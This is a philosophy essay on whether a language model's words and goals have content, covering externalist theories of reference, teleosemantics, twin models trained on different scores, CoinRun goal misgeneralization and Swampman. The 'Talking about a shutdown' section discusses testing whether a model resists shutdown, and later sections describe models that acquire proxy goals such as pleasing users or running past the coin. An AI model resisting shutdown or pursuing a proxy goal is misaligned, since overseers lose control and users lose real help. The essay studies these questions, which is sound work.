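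The intention can be implicit. Sita has it if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has nothing comparable. Its tokens need not be units of meaning, and "bat" has the same code whether the text is about caves or cricket. Engineers can also train the same kind of network on proteins or brain scans. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a model's outputs have only "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

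The evidence from tokens is weak. The code for "bat" is only the network's input, and each layer then combines it with information from the surrounding words, so the activations for "bat" differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. A person's ears also receive the same sound in both cases. Whether the later activations amount to concepts is a further question, which neither the token codes nor the use of similar networks on proteins settles.

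In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. He says the purpose of Kripke's intention is to make a speaker's later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. People need the intention only when they first pick up the name. After that they use it automatically, and it keeps its reference unless they decide to use it differently. Pretraining provides this continuity for a model by adjusting the network until it uses words as the texts do. Koch concludes that names in a model's output refer to the same things as in human text. He extends this to "paradigm terms", which apply to whatever is of the same type as certain samples. These include "water" and "gold", and words for social kinds such as "money" and "point guard".

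A training process could plausibly take the place of an intention here. But pretraining directly preserves only patterns of use, and words with the same pattern of use can refer to different things. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community that speaks English\*, a language with the syntax of English but wildly different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on ours. An externalist can accept this, because the case is like the reservoir pair, except that the communities differ in their conventions instead of their liquids.

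Fine-tuning is a greater problem for this account. Koch notes that engineers could train a system to depart from human usage, and that pretraining happens not to do so. After pretraining, a company might reward its model for describing every attempt to sell an upgrade as "help". The company would then have deliberately given the model's word a new use, much as the aardvark's owner did with "Napoleon".

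### The makers' purposes

In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that pretraining is a way of borrowing words. He argues that it uses people's posts as data about sequences of words, just as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what Kant meant. He relies partly on ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is poor evidence when the value of a model's statements is in dispute. The comparison with counting also understates what a model learns, and Wheeler himself says that pretraining produces an implicit semantics.

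Wheeler argues that a model's sentences get their meaning from its designers' intentions. For example, a father and son, both called Samuel, share an e-mail account, and their bank's program sends a "Message for SAMUEL". The name refers to one of them, although no employee has either man in mind, because the bank and its customers set up the system to address particular people. Similarly, a thermostat can display a true statement about a room's temperature because its makers designed it to do so. He says that ChatGPT's makers designed it to give true and relevant answers, and that its words refer because the design succeeded. On this view, the words of an accidental duplicate of the model would mean nothing, because nobody would have designed it for this purpose.

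In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald object with a case that resembles the two-lab pair. One team builds a model to measure the probability of sentences for another program, and a second team builds the same model as a chatbot. Lederman and Mahowald say it would be odd if only the second team's model could produce meaningful text. Wheeler could accept this result, since it is hardly odder than his view of an accidental duplicate. But he would then have to say that the meaning of a downloaded model's output depends on why somebody built the model, even if everyone who uses it has forgotten the reason.

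### Copied words and new names

Lederman and Mahowald first consider an account on which a model is more like a photocopier than a speaker. If the wind blows a page into a faulty photocopier, the word "Shakespeare" on the accidental copy still refers to the poet. A model's individual words could get their reference from human text in the same way. For a new sentence to have a meaning as a whole, something more is needed, and they suggest that this is the model's sensitivity to whether text is intelligible. If engineers trained it on gibberish, for example, it would output gibberish. A program that draws single words at random lacks this sensitivity, so if it happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the name would refer but the sentence as a whole would mean nothing.

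The photocopier account has trouble explaining new names. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy in a famous pamphlet, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, although no text in the training data used it for him. In Lederman and Mahowald's even clearer example, a model draws a new picture out of keyboard characters and then names its parts, which no human could have written about before the model drew them.

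The user's intentions don't solve the problem either, because a random process could have generated the same prompt and the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre. The reference would be easy to explain if the model itself intended the name to stand for him. According to interpretationism, a theory associated with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. The explanation must predict accurately, cover many circumstances and be easy to use. Gravity explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, but someone's desire for coffee explains what they buy much better than atomic physics does. Lederman and Mahowald think that if interpretationism is true, there is already evidence that models have intentions.

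A model that has intentions could also meet Kripke's requirement, but it would need the particular intention to use "help" as other people do. Inventing a name for Robespierre is not evidence of that intention. Better evidence would be that the model corrects how it uses a word when someone shows it the mistake. Many philosophers would still object that behaviour alone does not establish what a system intends.

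### Externalism without its human-specific parts

Philosophers wrote the existing theories of reference with people in mind, so the theories mention beliefs and intentions. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) propose keeping the general pattern of these theories and removing what is specific to humans. In their main example, a bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. A diagram of the network, with its roughly 150,000 connections, doesn't help her. With different training data, the same initial network could have come to evaluate political affiliation instead. Cappelen and Dever answer that the number gets its meaning from its causal history.

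Gareth Evans held that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a speaker associates with it. Cappelen and Dever drop the speaker's beliefs from this account, so that an AI system can refer to the dominant source of a set of information it received in training. Koch suggests that statistics about neighbouring words could serve as that information in a language model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source of what a model has learned about the name, a bank's chatbot that tells some other Muhammad his credit score would refer to the boxer. The objection is serious if the model has a single file of information for each name, but less so if its context-dependent activations keep different Muhammads apart.

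Another difficulty arises with SmartCredit, whose programmers scored its outputs against ratings that human credit assessors had given in old cases. The assessors' opinions caused those ratings at least as directly as the borrowers' creditworthiness did, so an appeal to causes doesn't settle which of the two the output represents. For such choices, Cappelen and Dever add a principle that favours the interpretation that lets people learn most from the output. Lederman and Mahowald think this principle is too permissive. If a species of frog evolved to make a croak that sounded like "rain" only on nights before wet weather, people could learn from it, but the frog would not be using an English word.

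### What fixes "help"

Mandelkern and Linzen took their examples from names and natural kinds. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reply as internalists that the histories of most words, such as "democracy" and "love", lead back to concepts rather than to named things or natural kinds. These concepts organise people's knowledge, bodily states and actions. On this view, people understand each other because their inner languages overlap, and models lack the mental structures that let people refer to the world. Baggio and Murphy still want to check a model's output for truth. They suggest that a model's summary of physics papers can be about electrons even though neither the model nor its words refer to electrons.

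"Help" is more like "love" than like "Peano", so their objection matters for a goal report. Applied to "My goal is to help users", the accounts give these results:

| Account | What reference requires | What fixes "help" |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | Membership of a speech community | The usage behind the pretraining text, if the model is a member |
| Koch | Training that keeps the model's use of a word continuous with human use | The pretraining text, if "help" is a paradigm term |
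| Photocopier account in Lederman and Mahowald | A causal link to meaningful human text | The pretraining text and any later examples that people wrote |
| Cappelen and Dever | A suitable causal source in training | Mostly the pretraining text, with a preference for readings that inform users |
| Wheeler | A purpose that the designers gave the model and that it fulfils | The developers |
| Ostertag | More than history, and perhaps an intention to defer | Undecided, but history alone does not |
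| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | An implicit intention | Nothing, though readers supply a meaning |
| Baggio and Murphy | Human concepts and intentions | Nothing, though the sentence may be about helping |

Koch's argument applies better to "users" than to "help", because a user is a social role, like a point guard, while people don't seem to have introduced "help" by pointing at samples. The photocopier account doesn't need this distinction, and it explains a model's use of an old word like "help" better than its use of "Marion Starlight". So if models' words refer at all, human text is the best candidate for what gives "help" its ordinary meaning.

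The difference between the pretraining text and the developers is smaller than the table suggests. Wheeler's developers want the model to use English as people do, so they normally pass on the meaning that "help" already has. The two sources differ when a company gives a word a special sense, as with the upgrades, or uses "user" only for its paying customers.

The person using the model may be a third source. Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a message and use it with the sender's reference for the rest of that conversation. If the same is true of "water", this is one way the imported model in the reservoir pair could come to refer to H₂O.

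### What "I" refers to

The word "I" cannot keep the reference it had in human text, because there it referred to the person who wrote each diary or letter, not to the model. At most, a model can adopt the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking or writing. Baggio and Murphy doubt that this rule applies to a model, because "I" and "here" require a speaker with a position in social and physical space. A network that serves customers on several continents has no obvious position of this kind.

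The word "I" in a model's output might refer to the model's weights. Cappelen and Dever distinguish an AI system as an abstract mathematical structure, which exists outside space and time, from the physical things that implement it. If "I" referred to the abstract list of numbers, it would refer to the same thing in the outputs of Lab A's and Lab B's models, because their lists are identical. Anyone who thinks the two models have different goals must therefore take "I" to refer to something with its own history, such as a particular copy of the file or a running process.

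Chalmers has recently asked what we talk to when we talk to a language model. He favours something closer to the individual conversation, a thread of processing that continues from one message to the next whichever machines do the work. The model itself is a poor candidate because it takes part in many conversations at once and may be following contrary instructions in two of them. A process on one piece of hardware is not much better, because a company can move a conversation between machines and run many conversations on one machine. If the speaker is a thread, "My goal is to help users" reports the goal of that thread, and another thread with the same weights might have a different goal.

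The word "I" might instead refer to a character. Baggio and Murphy discuss the idea that a model plays roles, and suggest that its characters may be better candidates for membership of our linguistic community than the model itself. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" is speaking as Hamlet, not lying about himself. The same weights can produce the lines of a helpful assistant or of a pirate who wants treasure. If "I" refers to the assistant character, the goal report can be true of that character, just as it is true that Hamlet wants revenge, even if the network has a different goal or none.

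John Perry's work on self-locating thought shows why it matters which of these is right. Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess, and then realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped to see to his own sack only when he thought "I am making a mess". No name or description could have replaced "I" in that thought, because he might not have known that it applied to him.

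A model could similarly have learned from news articles that a certain company's assistant aims to help users, and could repeat this even if it had no connection to the model's own behaviour. Its sentence expresses a self-locating thought only if the state that causes the sentence also guides the behaviour of the system that produces it. This is a reason to prefer the thread when someone asks about goals in order to predict behaviour, because the thread receives the instructions and carries out the next step. Playing a character is one of the things the thread does.

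### Talking about a shutdown

Safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that they let people correct them or turn them off. In *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, Wentworth criticises a supposed demonstration of this. A user typed that they needed to shut the model down to adjust its goals and asked whether that was all right, and the model agreed. Wentworth points out that nobody had tried to shut the model down. It had only replied in text to a sentence about a shutdown. Someone who wanted to shut it down would press a reset button or stop the process on the server, and would not need to ask.

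The demonstration still fails if the exchange is treated as a scene between two characters. The user character has only said that a shutdown is coming, and the assistant character has only said that it won't resist, so either could be lying within the story. Wentworth suggests having a narrator tell the model that the user is about to shut the assistant down, describe what the assistant can see, and then ask what the assistant does. The answer would be some evidence about the assistant character.

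Wentworth describes the mistake as confusing symbols with what they refer to. The externalists may be right that "shut down" in a model's output refers to shutdowns, but a reader can still make this mistake. People in a building that isn't burning can talk about fires and promise to leave calmly if one breaks out. Similarly, a model's sentence can be about shutdowns in general without being a response to an actual one.

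A model's words are more closely connected to events when the model is part of an agent, a program that writes plans in ordinary language and carries them out through other software. Wentworth proposes pausing such an agent during a task and adding a note to its stored observations that the user is trying to shut it down. Researchers would then let it continue and check whether it planned to allow the shutdown and carried out that plan. He expects that passing this test would be real evidence of corrigibility for that agent, but not for the same language model in other uses. The test would also miss the dangers that worry him most, which don't show in a system's visible behaviour.

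## Training as the source of a goal's content

A model can learn the word "help" from human text without having helping as a goal. If it does have a goal, something must make that goal about solving users' problems rather than about pleasing them. Shared English usage can't determine this for the models from Lab A and Lab B, because both labs use the word in the same way and differ only in what they measured when they scored the models' replies. That difference could matter under teleosemantics, a family of theories that ties the content of a state to what evolution, learning or training selected the state to do.

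### Content from function

On a simpler theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) sets out Jerry Fodor's objection to this. Suppose dogs cause a certain pattern of activity in someone's brain, and a horse seen in poor light causes it too. On the simple theory, the pattern represents dogs or badly lit horses, so the person who reacts to the horse has made no mistake. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image will reach left for an object on the right. Their visual states carry as much information about the object's position as before, so information alone can't explain the error as a misrepresentation.

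Goals raise the same problem. If a goal's content were whatever the goal state tends to bring about, no system could fail to achieve its goal.

Something can have a function it fails to perform. A failing heart still has the function of pumping blood, because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Ruth Millikan applies this idea to representation by looking at which parts of an organism use a state and the conditions under which they used it successfully in the past. Fred Dretske holds that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can get that function from learning as well as evolution. Karen Neander focuses on what causes the state. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, she holds that certain perceptual states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects, because toads whose states responded to such objects caught more flies.

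The account of function in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) fits AI models best because it does not require a long evolutionary past. In Shea's example, a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile. The clapping then has the function of making the parent smile, regardless of evolutionary history. Shea also requires that the system produce the outcome robustly, meaning from different starting points and despite obstacles.

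Some of the states Shea discusses are directive, meaning that they represent a condition they are supposed to bring about. A goal state is directive. Under the teleosemantic rule, if training kept a model's goal state because it produced a certain outcome, that outcome is the state's content. Shea developed his theory for simple states below the level of human beliefs and desires, so anyone who applies it to a chatbot's goals assumes that those goals are more like these simple states than like a person's considered aims.

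### How gradient descent keeps a state

The rule assumes that training selects states, as evolution selects organs. Reinforcement learning shows most clearly how this could be true. Let $p_w(y \mid q)$ be the probability that a model with weights $w$ gives the reply $y$ to the prompt $q$, and let $r$ be the score for that reply. In one simple method, the update is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,(r-b)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid q).$$

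The last factor, the gradient, lists how much a slight increase in each weight would raise the logarithm of the reply's probability. The number $b$ is a baseline, such as the average score, and $\eta$ is a small number that limits the size of the step.

Suppose a user asks the model to repair a program. The model produces one reply that works, which scores 1, and one that fails, which scores 0. If the baseline is 0.5, the factor $r-b$ is +0.5 for the working reply and −0.5 for the failed one. The algorithm therefore adjusts each weight to make the working reply more likely and the failed one less likely. The weights that most influenced a reply change the most.

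Suppose that a pattern of activations makes the model check a repair before sending it. If replies that depend on this pattern usually score above the baseline, the updates strengthen the weights that produce it. After many thousands of updates, the pattern is a stable part of how the model works. To explain why it is there, we would cite the scores and whatever caused them.

Goldstein and Levinstein say training differs from natural selection in one crucial way, because the algorithm calculates which changes will reduce the error and makes those, whereas mutations are random. They argue that this difference does not matter for teleosemantics, since both processes give a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem right, because a trait's function depends on why the trait stayed, not on how it first appeared. Reinforcement learning also has a random element,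 since the program picks each reply's tokens partly by chance.

Training also differs from evolution in that gradient descent repeatedly alters one network, while evolution selects among many organisms. In this respect training is more like the child learning to clap than the evolution of the heart. Shea counts both learning and evolution as sources of function.

The teleosemantic rule fits pretraining and fine-tuning on example replies less well, because in both the algorithm compares the model's probabilities with existing text. Nobody receives the model's own replies during this training, so they can't help or please anyone. If a model learned to write "My goal is to help users" only in this way, training selected its states at most for matching the text. Under the rule, a goal of helping requires that the model's past replies helped someone, or at least had effects that someone scored.

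### What pretraining and fine-tuning count as success

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, set two conditions for an internal state to refer to something in the world. The state must carry information about that thing, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. They argue that language models can meet the first condition indirectly, through human text.

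To meet the second condition, a model needs a standard of success that depends on the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière find one mainly in fine-tuning with human feedback, in which people rank replies by norms such as truthfulness and helpfulness. This training keeps states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière have since added, more tentatively, that prediction alone may be enough in narrow domains. For example, a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because tracking it improves its predictions.

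*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) uses an example to separate the two standards of success. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and for a while hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

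Williams determines which task a model has by looking at what shaped its dispositions. Pretraining rewards probable continuations. These are often true, but pretraining would favour a false continuation if it were more probable, because it rewards only probability. Fine-tuning can differ because human raters reject some replies for being false or unhelpful. Williams says that fine-tuning selects against inappropriate replies "in virtue of" their inappropriateness. A model with only pretraining therefore has the task of predicting text, while a fine-tuned model can have the task of giving true and useful answers.

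How far this applies to a real model depends on what its raters did. If a rater looks up the capital of Poland, the score depends on Poland, but if the rater goes by memory, it depends on what the rater believes. A tired rater may reward whatever sounds confident. Many developers also train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the raters' preferences, and then use its output as the score. The reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the reply, so during that stage the score depends on features of the text that were correlated with raters' approval earlier. Scores from automatic tests of code depend more clearly on the world, because the program has to run.

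### Breaking the tie between Lab A and Lab B

The two-lab case has no reward model to complicate it, because Lab A and Lab B entered their scores directly. For each training conversation $i$, let $S_i$ be 1 if the user's problem was solved and 0 if not, and let $P_i$ be 1 if the user said they were satisfied and 0 if not. Lab A entered $S_i$ and Lab B entered $P_i$. By assumption, $S_i=P_i$ in every conversation.

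We can tell which outcome training selected for from how each lab produced its scores, but not from the scores alone. If the problem in one conversation had remained unsolved and the user had still said yes, Lab A's staff would have run the program, seen it crash and entered 0, while Lab B's staff would have heard the yes and entered 1. No such conversation occurred in training, but how each lab would have scored it is still a fact about that lab's procedure, just as it is a fact about an unused smoke alarm that smoke would set it off.

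Biologists and philosophers distinguish selection *of* things that have a property from selection *for* the property. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the distinction with a children's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes and a series of shelves whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. When a child shakes the tube, only the smallest balls reach the bottom, and in this toy all the smallest balls are green. The toy selects green balls, but it selects them for being small, since a large ball painted green would still not fit through the holes.

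Training at both labs was a selection of states that led to solved problems and satisfied users. Lab A selected those states for solving problems, and satisfaction accompanied this, like the green paint. Lab B selected them for getting users to say they were satisfied. On the teleosemantic rule, Lab A's model therefore has the goal of solving users' problems, while Lab B's model has the goal of getting users to say they are satisfied. If a user gets a wrong answer about a tax form but says they are satisfied, Lab A's model has missed its goal and Lab B's has achieved it, even though the two models have the same weights and gave the same answer.

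This result may surprise the people at Lab B, who wanted a model that helps users and asked about satisfaction because it was a convenient sign of help. Their aim helps explain why training kept a state only by leading them to choose that question. A programming error could produce a goal even further from anyone's intentions. Suppose Lab A's script read the wrong spreadsheet column and recorded whether the user had closed the support ticket. If closed tickets matched solved problems throughout training, the weights would again be the same, but the model's goal would be closed tickets, which nobody at the lab had thought of as an aim. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the even stranger possibility that training gives models contents that match no human concept.

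Teleosemantics therefore conflicts with the view that a model's purpose comes from its designers' intentions. Shea does allow deliberate design as a source of functions, so he could say that Lab B's model has two conflicting functions, one from its design and one from its training. But training made the model's internal states what they are, and Lab B's staff did not design any of those states or know what they were.

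### The frog, the fly and the choice of outcome

The conclusion about Lab B is less secure than the one about Lab A. Users usually said yes because their problems had been solved, so the solved problems also help to explain the high scores. Whether the problem was solved made no difference to Lab B's score once the user's answer was fixed. But if that rules out solved problems as the outcome training selected for, the same reasoning rules out the user's answer, which made no difference to the update once the number in the record was fixed. Training would then have selected for "a 1 in the record" in both labs.

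Philosophers know this difficulty from the frog. A frog flicks its tongue at small, dark, moving things, including pellets that an experimenter throws past it. Its ancestors survived because most of these things were flies, and because flies are food. The state that triggers the tongue might represent a small dark thing, a fly or food, and the frog's evolutionary history includes all three. The same kinds of candidate arise for the models:

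| | Frog | Lab A's model | Lab B's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What usually goes with success | A small, dark, moving thing | A reply that reads like a solution | A reply that reads like a solution |
| Useful outcome | Catching a fly | The problem is solved | The problem is solved and the user says yes |
| What makes selection keep the state | Food, and so survival and offspring | A score of 1 | A score of 1 |

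Neander's theory favours the small dark thing as the content of the frog's representation, while Millikan's favours food, because that is what the frog's digestive system needed. Shea leaves the content somewhat indeterminate between a fly and a flying nutritious object, and jokingly calls it "something flyish". He thinks a frog is too simple for there to be a more precise answer.

One way Shea rules out candidate contents is to require that a state's content show how that state contributes to success. Frogs have several ways of getting food, and if every state involved represented only "something worth eating", the description would lose the differences between those states. This requirement is a good reason not to treat "a score of 1" as the content of a model's goals. Training kept every useful state because it raised scores, so that content would apply to all of them and would not explain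 what any one of them does. The reason would be weaker if a model had learned how its developers calculate scores and used this knowledge to choose its replies, and the score itself might then be the best candidate.

Shea also excludes arbitrary lists as contents. Even if a frog's ancestors ate only three species of fly, "fly" is a better explanation of why the tongue-flick survived than "species one or species two or species three". Similarly, Lab A's staff checked whether programs ran, whether refunds arrived and whether sums were right, and "the user's problem is solved" explains all these scores together better than the list does.

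Varied training narrows a goal's content further. Shea gives the example of the system that people and animals use to judge which of two groups has more members. The system represents number rather than, say, total surface area, because only number is common to the many situations in which the system has brought rewards. A lab could similarly score a model on many kinds of problem, with users who differ in how easily they are pleased.

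Philosophers disagree about whether anything removes the remaining indeterminacy. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that existing theories fail to remove it and offers a new version of teleosemantics based on explanation. Karl Bergman proposes accepting that some representations have indeterminate contents, much as some words are vague. He adds that this need not make ordinary beliefs and desires indeterminate. If he is right about simple states, the goal of Lab B's model may be indeterminate between solved problems and satisfied users. The goal of Lab A's model would still be different, because user satisfaction played no part in causing Lab A's scores.

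### CoinRun

An experiment published in 2022 by Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced a similar ambiguity in a real system. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how they trained a network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and monsters. The character starts at the left of each level, and the network receives a reward when the character touches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. They then tested the network on levels with the coin in random places. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

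The training rewards fitted two goals equally well, "get the coin" and "get to the far right", and the network's later behaviour suggests that it had learned the second. On the teleosemantic rule, however, its goal is to touch the coin, because the game's code made the reward depend on the coin and so training selected for touching it. A character that runs past the coin has therefore missed its goal. Shea compares such cases to a guided missile whose target stays the same even though the missile wrongly represents its own position and reliably lands a kilometre too far north.

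A defender of the other reading can also appeal to the training history. The state that steered the character to the right survived because going right led to the coin. Its immediate contribution was to bring the character to the end of the level, so "get to the far right" is a fair description of what it was for. The same question arises about whether the frog's state is for catching a fly or for getting food. The training history includes both reaching the far right and getting the coin, and the rule does not determine which of them is the goal.

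CoinRun becomes another two-lab case if a second team programs the game to reward reaching a certain spot at the far right, and the coin always lies on that spot. With the same seed, the two teams' networks would receive the same rewards at every step and so end up with the same weights. On the teleosemantic rule, the first network's goal would be the coin and the second's would be the spot.

Langosco and colleagues found that networks failed to pursue the coin much less often when it was moved in a small percentage of the training levels. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), Stuart Armstrong and colleagues reported an agent that went for the coin on the changed levels without receiving any new reward information. Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the general problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They proved that training for a high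 average reward can teach a network the wrong goal, because levels that distinguish the goals may be too rare to affect the average much. They also proved that this can't happen if training minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible reward on any level. In simple grid worlds, methods based on this idea were more reliable than the usual method, though they did not always find the ideal solution.

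All these methods work by changing the weights. They help a developer who wants a network to pursue the coin, but they can't distinguish between two training histories that produced the same weights.

### The chance copy and Swampman

The chance copy's weights came from a faulty storage device, not from training, so no outcome explains why it has any of its states. On the teleosemantic rule, it therefore has no goals, even though it would repair programs and answer questions exactly as the trained model does.

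Donald Davidson's Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a man, raises the same problem. He walks home, greets the family and asks for dinner, but if content requires a history of selection or learning, he does not want dinner. Many philosophers find this unbelievable. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes an informal survey in which this was the most important reason that philosophers sympathetic to naturalistic theories gave for not adopting teleosemantics. The objection is that a perfect duplicate of something with goals should have goals too. The duplicate can do everything that the original's goals enable it to do, and we would explain and predict its behaviour in the same way.

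Millikan replies that the duplicate, Swampman, does not belong to the same kind as the original. Biologists define species, including humans, by descent, so a creature with no ancestors is not human. What we know about humans might hold for Swampman, but only by accident. Shea thinks this reply is incomplete. Swampman would fall off a cliff just as a human does, and not by accident, because the laws of gravity apply to anything with mass. Millikan has to explain why facts about content depend on descent when facts about falling do not.

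David Papineau replies that the historical theory describes what content has turned out to be in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures. If there were many of them, we might use a different notion of content. Shea answers that this would not favour the historical theory if a notion based on present properties worked equally well, so a defender of the historical theory has to show that the present-based notion works less well.

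Shea's own argument uses two imaginary machines that formed by accident. Catcher reaches for moving objects and catches them. Misser reaches slightly to one side, so that objects glance off the edge of its hand. Each does this reliably from many positions. If reliable behaviour were enough for content, catching an object would count as a failure for Misser. And if an accident made Catcher behave like Misser, Catcher would have acquired a new goal and begun to achieve it, rather than developed a fault. Shea concludes that when the machines first form, nothing makes one right and the other wrong. He holds that we attribute content in order to explain success and failure, so without these there is nothing for content to explain.

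The same argument applies to the chance copy. A second faulty device might produce a file that gives confident wrong answers to every question about tax. We would call the chance copy better, but only because it is more useful to us. The argument is persuasive if the purpose of attributing goals is to explain success and failure. But someone who attributes goals to predict what a system will do next has no reason to treat the chance copy differently from the trained model.

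Shea limits the implausible consequence in two ways. He allows that a swamp human's conscious states and thoughts might have content from the start, since his theory covers only simpler states. He also holds that a swamp system soon acquires functions. If Catcher gets feedback and improves, catching becomes something it has learned to do, and a later change that made it miss would be a fault. Landau and Keren think this is important for AI. A theory that required biological evolution would have trouble attributing content to any language model's states, whereas on Shea's account learning and use are enough. But learning is also a kind of history, so his account still requires a state to have a history in order to have content, though it accepts more kinds of history.

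Landau and Keren mainly criticize the claim that large AI models are converging on a shared representation of reality. Researchers support this claim by showing that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. Landau and Keren reply that similar internal structure does not determine what the structure represents. To establish that, researchers would have to identify the relevant states, trace which later parts of the network use them, and show how they contribute to success at a task. The models from Lab A and Lab B are an extreme example because their internal structures match perfectly. Tracing how their states are used would give the same result for both, so any difference in content would have to come from what counts as success.

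The chance copy can't acquire functions as easily as Catcher can, because a model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest an exception when a model picks up a new task from examples in a conversation, which they count as learning even though the weights don't change. Any function gained this way would disappear when the conversation ended.

Shea offers a more lasting route. On his view, a state can also get a function by helping the system that contains it to persist. He imagines a swamp machine that keeps returning to a power source and so keeps running. Suppose a company installs the chance copy on its help desk, and after a year renews the service because the model has solved customers' problems. Solving problems would then partly explain why the model is still running, and the chance copy would have begun to acquire a goal. The same could happen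 to Lab B's model. If its customers keep it because it solves their problems, and would have dropped it if it had only pleased them, its goal may gradually come to match that of Lab A's model with no change to its weights.

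## The case that content is fixed from inside

If training fixes a goal's content, the models from Lab A and Lab B have different goals, even though they would behave identically in every possible situation. Internalists think this is a reason to doubt that training fixes it. We attribute goals to systems to explain their behavior, and a difference in goals seems to explain nothing if both systems would always behave the same way.

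### The argument from causal explanation

For any pair of models with equal weights, the internalist can argue as follows:

1. We attribute a goal to a model to explain its behaviour, and the goal's content is part of the explanation. For example, the model rewrites a failed repair because its goal is to solve the user's problem.
2. Models with equal weights, running on the same software, produce the same outputs from the same inputs and random choices.
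3. Whatever explains this behaviour must therefore be the same in both models.
4. So the goals that explain their behaviour have the same content.

Jerry Fodor and Stephen Stich developed this line of thought for human psychology. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) assumes that thinking is a kind of computation. A computation depends only on the form of its symbols, not on whether they are true or what they refer to. One of his examples is Terry Winograd's program, which took orders in English, stacked imaginary blocks and reported what it had done. Winograd had arranged the program's memory to hold whatever it would have held if the blocks had been real. Fodor remarks that all the program's beliefs were false, but this had no effect on how it ran.

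A language model certainly computes, though whether human thinking is computation is controversial. Stich's version of the argument fits language models well. According to *Individualism, Causal Powers, Explanation*, Stich holds that a person's history and surroundings matter to psychology only so far as they influence the person's inner physical states. If one driver reads that a bridge is closed and another hears it on the radio, both take the detour. Similarly, a model's training can influence its later behaviour only through the weights it produces.

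For an AI model, the internalist's claim is about the weights together with the program that runs them. In *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, Chalmers discusses Justin Fisher's example of creatures whose brains work only when cosmic rays hit them a hundred times a second, and other creatures whose brains work only without the rays. For an instant, a brain of each kind could be physically identical while one creature was driving and the other was playing the saxophone. Chalmers responds that twins must also share their local dispositions, meaning that the same inner states lead to the same next states. A file of weights needs the same qualification, because different software could use the same numbers to do something else.

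A possible objection to step 2 is that the reservoir models would do different things if each had stayed on its own planet, since one would clean H₂O and the other XYZ. Fodor later answered that we should compare what things can do in the same surroundings. Lifting a hundred kilograms on the Moon does not make an astronaut stronger than someone who fails to lift that much on Earth. Likewise, the two models open the same valves when they are installed at the same waterworks.

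Fodor also drew a comparison with physics, which Egan (1991) examines in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*. In it, every particle in the universe counts as an H-particle while a certain coin lies heads up, and as a T-particle while it lies tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle's kind, but physicists can ignore this because it doesn't change what the particles do. Fodor held that distinguishing Oscar's thoughts from his twin's would be useless to psychology in the same way. An internalist can say the same about the difference between Lab A's file and Lab B's.

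### Burge's reply

Burge answered in *Individualism and Psychology* (1986). He accepts that surroundings can affect a thinker only through the thinker's body: "Causation is local." But he denies that we must therefore classify thoughts by bodily facts alone. The twins' liquids help determine what kind of thought each man has without acting on his mind by a route that bypasses his body, just as a person's marriage helps determine whether they are a widow without acting on their body.

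Other sciences classify things in this way. Egan points out that geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how each formed, just as biologists classify species by descent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* gives Burge's example of an organ that pumps waste, which is not a heart even if a surgeon could successfully use it to replace one.

We can classify behaviour by its surroundings too. Oscar asks for water, while his twin makes the same sounds and asks for a different liquid. Egan describes two physically identical answering machines that produce different messages. One, made for single people, greets callers with "I love you", and the other, at the Isle of View Hotel, makes the same sounds to give the hotel's name. An externalist can also say that the reservoir models write different reports when both output "The water is clean."

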